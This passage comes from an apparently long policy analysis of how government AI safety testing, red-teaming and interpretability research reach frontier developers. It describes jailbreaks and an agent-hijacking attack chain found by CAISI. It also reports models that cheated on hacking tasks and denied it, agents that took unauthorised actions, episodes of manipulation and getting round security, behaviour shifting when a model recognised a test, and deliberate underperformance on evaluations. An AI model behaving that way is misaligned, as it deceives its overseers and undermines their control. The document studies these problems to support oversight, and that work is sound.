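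Ruberry (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that a few weeks later Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model was available only to selected American organisations, but so was Mythos 5, which the institute had been allowed to test. The company's reasons remain unclear, and the decision may have been unrelated to the earlier incident.

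Later in September, the White House asked American developers to keep unreleased models from the institute so that the US government could examine them first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). For about a month, the best-funded government testing team in the world could not count on seeing the most important new models, although anyone could still download Inspect.

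### What developers are likely to adopt

| What the government offers | Likely level of adoption | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Regular use, sometimes reported | The developer's own software |
| Published tests | Reported in safety documents for a year or two | Tests become too easy or leak into training data |
| Results of government tests | Reported, and occasionally able to change a decision | Access to the model before release |

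Companies are most likely to adopt the Inspect software because it saves them work and carries almost no risk of embarrassment. But a company can run an easy test in Inspect as readily as a hard one, so a developer's use of it is helpful mainly because it makes the next public test easier to install.

Published tests are nearly as easy to adopt, especially once someone has added them to Inspect Evals. But a developer can choose the ones it likes and drop them from its next model card without explanation. The results will seldom change a company's decision unless it has promised in advance to act on a particular score.

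A developer is most likely to learn something new from results the government produces itself, and those results are the hardest for it to dismiss. They are also the easiest to prevent, because an institute can write an excellent secret test and then wait months for access to a model.

If the laboratory publishes only a sample of GridTest's tasks, it can reduce these problems by having both the sample and the secret tasks run on the same model. A developer could run the sample every week during training, and UK AISI or CAISI could run the secret tasks before release. If the model did equally well on both, that would be some evidence that the weekly scores reflected its real ability. If it did much better on the secret tasks, the developer might have trained it to fail the sample, or the sample might be too hard.

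## Red-teaming: why findings travel faster than methods

A developer that gets a bad score on GridTest learns that its model could help plan an attack on the electricity network. Red-teamers can give the developer something easier to act on, such as a request that its safeguards should block but don't. A company can sometimes fix such a weakness within a day, and usually wants to. UK AISI and CAISI have probably changed developers' products more this way than with any tool they have released.

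### Findings, methods and tools

Suppose the laboratory behind GridTest also attacks a developer's safeguards, and its staff discover that the developer's filter misses a certain kind of question about sabotaging substations. This discovery is a finding, which concerns one version of one product and loses most of its value once the developer repairs the filter. The staff's way of deciding where to look is a method, which they can reuse on next year's filter or another company's. If they write software to do the searching, they have an automated red-teaming tool.

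An AI company can act on a red-teaming finding without knowing how the red-teamers discovered it. To use their method, the company needs people with similar skills. To use their tool, its engineers have to connect the tool to the company's models and safeguards, and rewrite parts of it when the safeguards change.

The laboratory also has more reason to withhold a method than a finding. If the developer knows exactly how the staff search, it can fix only the problems that search would find, and the next test will make the system look safer than it is. Criminals could also use a published attack tool.

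### One finding, from access to retest

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI learned how the product worked through early access, then attacked the released version in July 2025. The team found two new security flaws, which it at first thought attackers couldn't use because of OpenAI's other protections. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

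By then CAISI and OpenAI had learned different things. CAISI knew how OpenAI had designed the product, which it presumably has to keep confidential, and had practised a search method it could try on other companies' agents. OpenAI knew about two flaws and had learned a little of the method too, because it now understood that ordinary software flaws become more dangerous when an attacker can also mislead the AI. Everybody else heard about the attack in September, after the repair, without the details another developer would need to check its own agent quickly.

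CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws, so one of its red-teaming tools came from the company it was testing.

The last step is a retest, in which the testers attack the repaired version. Both sides then learn whether the repair dealt with the whole weakness or only with the example in the report. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest for these two flaws, so perhaps only OpenAI knows how good the repair was. UK AISI did retest OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI used the latest results to build special versions for further testing.

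### What the institutes found in 2025

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work, much of it on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for attempts to get dangerous help from a model.

| | CAISI and OpenAI | UK AISI and OpenAI | Both institutes and Anthropic |
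|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2025 | May to August 2025 | About a year to September 2025 |
| Target | ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Access | The product before release | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies | Prototype safeguards, unprotected models, design documents |
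| Weaknesses | Two | More than a dozen reports | Five kinds, with no total |
| Changes, according to the company | Repaired both flaws | Repaired the product, fixed how it enforced its policies, retrained classifiers | Patched some weaknesses, improved detection, redesigned part of the system |

Both companies gave the testers much more access than a criminal would have. OpenAI turned off the system that bans abusive accounts and let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt had come. This access makes the search faster, but it also makes the number of weaknesses found a poor measure of how easily an outsider could break in. Towards the end of the work with OpenAI, UK AISI could find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, only by using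 sophisticated techniques and setting off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they found one.

The government teams also built an automated system that improves attacks step by step. They used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and by September 2025 Anthropic was using that jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards. The company doesn't mention receiving the system itself. UK AISI published its automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, five months later. If the technique came out of the same work, Anthropic had the finding at least five months before the method was public.

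Outsiders can check very little of this. Both governments published only a few paragraphs at the time, in the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). They sent readers to the companies for details. So the companies wrote the fullest public account of what government testers had found wrong with their products, and could choose what to leave out. Beaumont later wrote that the biosecurity work with the two companies had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, but he didn't say how many were serious or which company had them.

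By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's protection against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute attributes such progress partly to companies' greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks. But it names neither system, so readers can't connect the improvement to the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic described.

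### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has given Anthropic something more lasting than a list of flaws. It began testing the company's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the results were too sensitive to publish.

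After a year of red-teaming in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully see it. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, which labels conversations automatically, much as a spam filter labels email. Neither side could share its most realistic test material, because of the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

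In a preliminary test, Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. These figures also reveal roughly what was in the test. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, and they made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test but 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts. The harmful share of the test was therefore:

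3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used more than 300 invented prompts. If it used 300, only about 80 were innocent. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of innocent prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent, so even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 innocent conversations, probably far more than the number of real threats.

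The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's conversations. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. On the four-level scale of adoption, it had reached regular use and public reporting by August 2025. The classifier affects how Anthropic responds to users more than whether the company releases a model.

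Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the classifier keeps secrets safe. But someone trying to build a weapon could also benefit from a model explaining and organising public information, and a company might want to know about the attempt even if the model's help was poor. The published test can't settle this, because it measured whether the classifier recognised worrying conversations, not how much those conversations would have helped anybody.

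Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. No other developer appears to have announced doing so. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims for a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months after Anthropic's announcement, still described uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build for nuclear risks.

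Another developer may have something similar that it doesn't discuss. To build its own classifier, a developer would need more than Anthropic's description. The NNSA would have to share its list and check the new classifier's results, and the developer would have to fit the classifier into its own monitoring system. Both sides would probably be quicker the second time.

### The GARD tools

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began in 2020, took the opposite approach and supported tools that anyone can download. It paid for research on attacks that trick AI systems, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. The best-known tool it supported is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM had already released in 2018. Another is Armory, which the contractor Two Six Technologies wrote to compare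 defences under the same conditions.

No frontier developer seems to have reported using ART or Armory to test the safeguards of a frontier model. Microsoft may have come closest. In 2021 it released Counterfit, a program that attacks AI systems and can run ART's attacks, and said its own red team used it. But the team wrote new software, PyRIT, for generative AI.

The main reason is probably that GARD addressed a different problem. Most of ART's attacks make small changes to an image or other input until a classifier gives the wrong answer. Frontier developers worry more about people who persuade a chatbot to help with a weapon or who hijack an AI agent. The same mismatch held back Dioptra. The Defense Department was a more suitable user for DARPA's work, since it wants to know whether an enemy can fool its cameras. In 2024, DARPA began handing over GARD's results to the Pentagon's digital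 and AI office.

UK AISI's open tools fit frontier models much better. They include ControlArena, which researchers use for experiments on AI control. Beaumont wrote that companies use these tools, but he didn't name any. Petri, the red-teaming tool with the clearest record of use at developers, came from one of them.

### Why companies take the finding and leave the tool

When testers report a finding about a company's product, they have already done the searching, so the company's engineers only have to make the repair. Ignoring the finding could hurt the company, because after an attack it would have to explain why it had disregarded a written warning. An attack tool, by contrast, costs money before it finds anything, and then produces a long list of possible weaknesses that somebody has to sort through. A developer with a large red team probably already has a similar tool designed around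 its own safeguards.

Secret knowledge makes the government's findings harder to replace. An NNSA physicist can recognise a dangerously accurate answer, but can't teach a company's engineers to do so without revealing classified information. Even confirming that an answer is right might reveal something. The list of warning signs let the NNSA share some of its judgement without the secrets behind it, but getting from the first tests to a working classifier took about sixteen months. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found in a day, because they involved no state secrets.

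The government can be useful without secret information, though. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent by using expertise in both cybersecurity and AI, which a developer can also hire. It still found something that OpenAI's own testers had missed, and OpenAI benefited without having to recruit anyone or install anything.

### Whether repairs are too narrow

A company can block the exact example in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. The export order of June 2026 put Anthropic under pressure to do this. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general model, to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When the government heard about this, it issued the order, which barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its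 users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

This finding did not follow the usual private route. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and said that weaker public models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them.

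The 99 per cent applies to one technique, so we can't infer from it how the classifier would do against a different one. But some repairs have been broader. When the institutes found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters couldn't detect, the company redesigned that part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. Narrow repairs can also add up if each one removes an easy way in. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is consistent with this, though new layers of defence probably also contributed.

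Developers can't respond to every report with a redesign, so they need a way to decide which findings warrant one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak is more severe if it gives an attacker abilities that other tools don't, works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. An agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown, or at least shortened the argument about it.

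### Testers who need the company's permission

CAISI and UK AISI get unreleased models and details of safeguards only because developers agree to provide them. If a team might lose access to the next model by writing a harsh report, it has some reason to write a milder one.

UK AISI has still published unwelcome results. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one of the institute's studies had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Two weeks later the institute published its account of the unauthorised actions by AI agents, which Stanciuc (2026) covered under the headline *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

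Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute the following month, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Even if the bad results had nothing to do with the decision, a tester could reasonably wonder whether they did, and be more careful next time.

The institute also depends on another government. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House's request for developers to withhold their models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan reported that after Washington relented, Britain's AI minister warned that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both beat the hardest simulated network it had built for hacking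 tests, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

Testers' dependence on developers for access probably threatens what the public learns more than it threatens the repairs. A developer that has asked for help with its safeguards wants to know about every weakness, so the testers have little reason to soften a private report. But a public report can embarrass the developer, and outsiders can't tell what the testers left out. An institute could reduce this problem by promising in advance to publish the same basic facts about every test after a fixed delay, including how many serious weaknesses it found and how many the developer had repaired. A missing report would then be obvious. The institute can also attack released products using only the access an ordinary customer has, which takes longer but leaves the developer less control over the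 test.

### Other developers' models

Fixing a weakness in ChatGPT Agent does not protect a rival's agent that has the same weakness, and an attacker can switch to the rival. The UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took experts many hours. More capable models were not much safer, with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attacks in a public competition. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

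Government testers can help here because they work with several competing developers. If UK AISI finds a weakness at one company, it can look for the same kind at the next without revealing where it found the first one. Companies can then benefit from the institute's method without acquiring it. But this reaches only the companies that agree to testing, and the institute has to repeat the work for each one.

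An institute could reach more developers by privately warning all of them about a new class of attack, then publishing a general description after, say, 90 days, a common deadline in software security. This would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published, the developer can't fix their copies. A warning would still help the developer with the next version, but attackers could keep using the old one.

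## Interpretability tools: the difficulty of transfer without access to the model

Open-weight models are the most capable models whose internals outsiders can freely study. A university group with a tool for reading a model's internals can't use it on ChatGPT unless OpenAI helps.

### What the tools need

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it calculates from them while processing an input. Interpretability tools mostly read or change activations, so their users need either the weights or help from someone who has them. Frontier developers keep the weights of their best models secret, partly because anyone who obtained them could run the models for free and remove their safeguards.

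Even with open weights, studying a large model takes a lot of memory and storage. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory. That would fill more than a dozen of the chips that well-equipped laboratories had at the time. Storing activations takes more space. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, produces 16,384 activations per layer for every word or part of a word it reads. Recording a single layer for a billion words or parts of words would take about 33 terabytes.

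Interpretability code is often written for one kind of model. TransformerLens, a popular free library, works only with language models that share a particular general design. NNsight, by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, is more flexible but still requires the model to be written in PyTorch. Google builds its Gemini models with different software, so its engineers would have to rewrite much of NNsight to use it.

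Many researchers therefore study small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open model in each. About 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 used only models that scored 40 per cent or less on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25 per cent. The best open models of 2024 scored more than 80 per cent.

### An experiment on NDIF

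The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open models for researchers who can't afford to run them. NSF said universities had no such access to the internal computations of leading models. NDIF's main computer is DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. DeltaAI belongs to NCSA, the Illinois centre that wrote the web server on which Apache was based.

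Researchers write their experiments in NNsight. In one of the team's examples, a researcher gives a small version of Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to a high value to see what happens.

1. Her computer downloads an outline of the model, without the weights, from Hugging Face, where the model's owner controls who may use it.
2. She writes three lines of code that set the neurons to 10 and save the output. NNsight doesn't run them yet. It turns them into an "intervention graph", a record of each operation and of where it reads from the model or writes to it.
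3. NNsight sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF.
4. NDIF already has the model in memory. It runs the model and makes her changes at the right points in the calculation. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine holds a slice of the weights and does its share.
5. NDIF sends back only what she asked to save, in this case the model's scores for each possible next word. The three neurons reverse the meaning of the answer, so the model may produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

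A researcher using NDIF can't use a value from a later layer to change an earlier one in the same run, since the later layer depends on the earlier one. Her changes also disappear when the run ends, so many researchers can share one copy of the model. In the team's tests, a researcher using her own machines waited longer for larger models to load, while NDIF added a short delay that was about the same for every model. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion weights or more.

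NDIF is free to researchers, but it covers only the open models that its staff have chosen to load, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which early testers used. It has never covered GPT or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that a company could offer the same service on a closed model without releasing the weights, and urged companies to do so. No frontier developer appears to have done it.

Developers don't need NNsight for their own research either. Anthropic, for example, had built an internal system, Garçon, by 2021. Each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model, because researchers can run any code on it and could interfere with one another's work. NDIF wastes less computing power, but that is a weak reason for a rich company to replace a system its staff already know.

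### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network designed to separate them. It takes the activations at one point in the model and rewrites them as a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

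Call the list of activations x. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present, then uses those strengths to rebuild x as closely as it can. Leaving out some constants, the rebuilt version is:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1, which is zero for most inputs, and d₁ is the feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as x. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

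L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

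Suppose a university finds a feature for deception in an open model with 9 billion weights. A frontier developer can't use that feature in its own model, because the feature is a list of numbers that has meaning only at one point in the open model. The developer's model probably uses lists of a different length, and even if the lengths matched, training would have arranged the concepts differently. The developer has to train a new autoencoder on its own model's activations and then search for a deception feature again.

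An autoencoder may not find the feature a company is looking for. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but it seemed to have one for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed as if it had been trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had evidently failed to capture much of what GPT-4 knew. A large model may also deceive people in ways that a small one can't, in which case the small model has no corresponding feature.

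### How the technique reached the companies

The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, showed that a program that learned to describe photographs with few active elements at a time developed elements resembling cells in the visual part of the brain. In 2022 Anthropic published work on how a small network can store more concepts than it has neurons, and suggested using this family of methods to recover them. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a London start-up, tried sparse autoencoders that December.

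In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and other researchers, most of them outside the big companies, used the technique on small open language models. Anthropic published a similar study about three weeks later. The two teams worked in parallel, so Anthropic would almost certainly have reached its results without Cunningham's paper. Within nine months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both applied the method to models they were selling.

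The papers still influenced work at OpenAI. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) cites the studies by Cunningham's group, Anthropic and OpenAI itself as the source of its autoencoders. OpenAI's researchers had compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave, picked out the features that had changed most, and tested which of them caused the misbehavior.

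Researchers also moved to Anthropic. Cunningham joined and was an author of its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the NNsight paper, helped lead a 2025 experiment there in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is discouraging for outside testers, but it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had the training data.

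Code seems to have transferred least. Each company wrote its own software to train autoencoders on its own systems, while mostly researchers outside the companies used the public libraries. Neel Nanda started TransformerLens after he left Anthropic because he found the free tools much worse than the ones he had used there. He later joined Google DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, who helped maintain TransformerLens and wrote a popular library for sparse autoencoders, joined UK AISI.

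This case fits Arora and colleagues' finding that companies gain more from trained people than from papers, though here the papers clearly mattered too. It is weaker evidence for government funding, because Cunningham's group relied mainly on charitable money and volunteers. It shows that outside research can reach a frontier developer, but not that public money was needed.

### Interpretability in release decisions

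Anthropic began including interpretability audits in its system cards with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest.

| Model | What Anthropic looked for | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests | Suppressing its recognition of tests made it behave somewhat worse in some experiments |
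| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Signs of cheating, deception and distress during training | Episodes of manipulation and of getting round security |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | What went on inside the model during reckless actions | Internal signs that it knew it was overstepping |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Whether recognising a test affected its choices | It did in 43 per cent of audited conversations |

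The tools seem to have been Anthropic's own. For Mythos Preview, whose card has a separate section on this work, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the model and picked out features for concepts such as deception. According to *Section 4b*, part of a set of online notes on the card, an automated system then sampled conversations from the model's training and flagged those where these features were unusually active. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, describes a second tool, the activation verbalizer, which is an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to describe activations in plain language. Its descriptions are sometimes made up, so the researchers trusted them only when the same concept appeared repeatedly. An outside group couldn't have built this tool, because building it required one copy of the model to train and another to study.

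Anthropic included these results in its safety documents, and in June it cited the finding about Mythos 5 in the summary of its alignment assessment. There is no sign that any of them delayed or stopped a release. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but that was because of the model's hacking ability.

The 43 per cent figure shows how hard it is to act on such a result. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Opus 5.5 had reached that level in 36 per cent of conversations and Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card gave almost no estimate of how the awareness had changed the model's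 behaviour. If the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better in tests than it would with customers, the other safety results are too favourable. Outsiders could make this criticism from the card alone, but they need Anthropic to run the experiment that would answer it.

### What companies give outside researchers

Public interpretability research depends heavily on companies publishing their models' weights. NDIF would have little to run if Meta and others had not done so. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders to test whether features that are easier to understand are also better for steering a model. They used two models from Google and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with 2 to 9 billion weights.

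Google DeepMind has also published hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models, so universities don't have to pay to train them. OpenAI released its training code with autoencoders for GPT-2, a model from 2019. These releases let outsiders improve the method, and the companies can use any improvement. But they also determine what outsiders study, and none gives access to a current frontier model. Anthropic's Petri was more useful for testing such models because it requires only a conversation with the model.

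Start-ups also supply interpretability tools. Goodfire released Ember, a paid service for reading and changing a model's features, and promised to publish the autoencoders behind it. It named Apollo Research and the Japanese company Rakuten among the users. Sharkey now works at Goodfire. The company resembles the hypothetical start-up that would sell a deception probe to every developer, but it started without an exclusive university licence.

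### Public programmes

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan treated interpretability as a matter of national security. The plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, argued that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It called for a DARPA programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, and for hackathons where outsiders would look for weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposed that the government fund research, sign joint agreements with interpretability experts, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI.

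The DARPA programme is called AI Forge. In January 2026 eight frontier AI companies met officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists fifteen, five of them under interpretability:

- finding which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, and predicting how they will behave under stress
- tracing failures that build up over many steps, without access to the model's internals
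- producing explanations automatically and checking that they are true
- explaining the plans and actions of AI agents
- judging scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts

Only some of this work requires access to a model's internals. The problem of long failures explicitly rules out using them, so a solution would work on a closed model and should be easier for a company to adopt.

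AI Forge pays for short university projects. Its manager, Matthew Marge, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that he expected each to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more and last up to a year. First-round projects were limited to $1.5 million each, with computing paid for separately. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports that nearly 130 universities responded to the initial call. At the end of August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The awards last twelve months, so there will be little to judge before late 2027.

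The design avoids some earlier mistakes. Companies helped to choose the problems, so there may be some demand for the answers. Universities have to share what they produce, preferably under a permissive licence, and DARPA told any that couldn't accept this not to respond. But the rules exclude the national laboratories, even as subcontractors. DARPA also says it picked problems with no immediate commercial payoff. That is a good reason for public funding, but it leaves developers with little reason of their own to install the results, and the armed forces may well be the first users.

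The most important question is whether the universities will get access to a model's activations or only to its answers. DARPA promises "frontier-scale compute and models", and applicants have to estimate how many model credits they need. Credits for a commercial model normally cover only its answers. If the companies provide nothing more, the teams working on internal mechanisms will have to use open models, as they do now.

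Britain has no separate interpretability programme of this kind. UK AISI's Alignment Project, worth roughly £27 million, covers interpretability among many other subjects, and the institute does some of the research itself. In one experiment in 2025, its researchers trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team tried to pick those out. Probes were more promising than talking to the models, but the team still couldn't reliably identify the ones that were underperforming. A developer whose model scores low on GridTest therefore couldn't yet depend on probes to find out whether the model did badly on purpose.

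### Whether public work is too far from the frontier

The pessimistic view is that universities study small models with tools that don't fit large ones, while developers have better models, more computing power and their own software. The system cards support this view. Anthropic's tools required a level of access to its models that no university has, and nothing suggests that a developer uses NNsight on its frontier models. The gap may also grow as companies turn to methods like the activation verbalizer, which need a frontier model as part of the tool.

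Defenders of public research can point to the people and ideas in those same tools, but the probe is an even better example. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal proposed simple probes for studying neural networks in 2016. Ten years later, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were both using probes to help catch dangerous requests to their commercial models. A developer still has to train a new probe for each model, but this takes little compute, and the method can be explained in a page. Sparse autoencoders take far more compute to rebuild, which may be why they have mostly remained a research tool.

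Outside researchers also check methods that companies have invested in. In 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler probes, even on tasks chosen to favour them. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in its own work that year and moved people to other projects. Anthropic kept using autoencoders, and it may be right to. The MIT group tested open models, and the method could be more useful on a much larger model, so criticisms of a method, like discoveries, can be hard to carry over to the models companies use.

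Public funders can also train people for less than it costs to compete with a company's tools. NDIF's training programme, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges according to HigherGov, may help developers more than its software does. NSF likewise hopes that AI Forge will increase the exchange of "talent and ideas" between universities, companies and government.

The optimists generally have the better case on methods and people, but the pessimists are right about software and probably will be until developers let outsiders run experiments on closed models. NDIF shows how this could work. UK AISI could send a developer an experiment that trains a deception probe on the new model, applies it during GridTest, and returns only the scores. The developer would have to check that the results didn't reveal too much about the model and assign an engineer or two to keep the service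 running, but this is a far smaller request than asking it to publish the weights.
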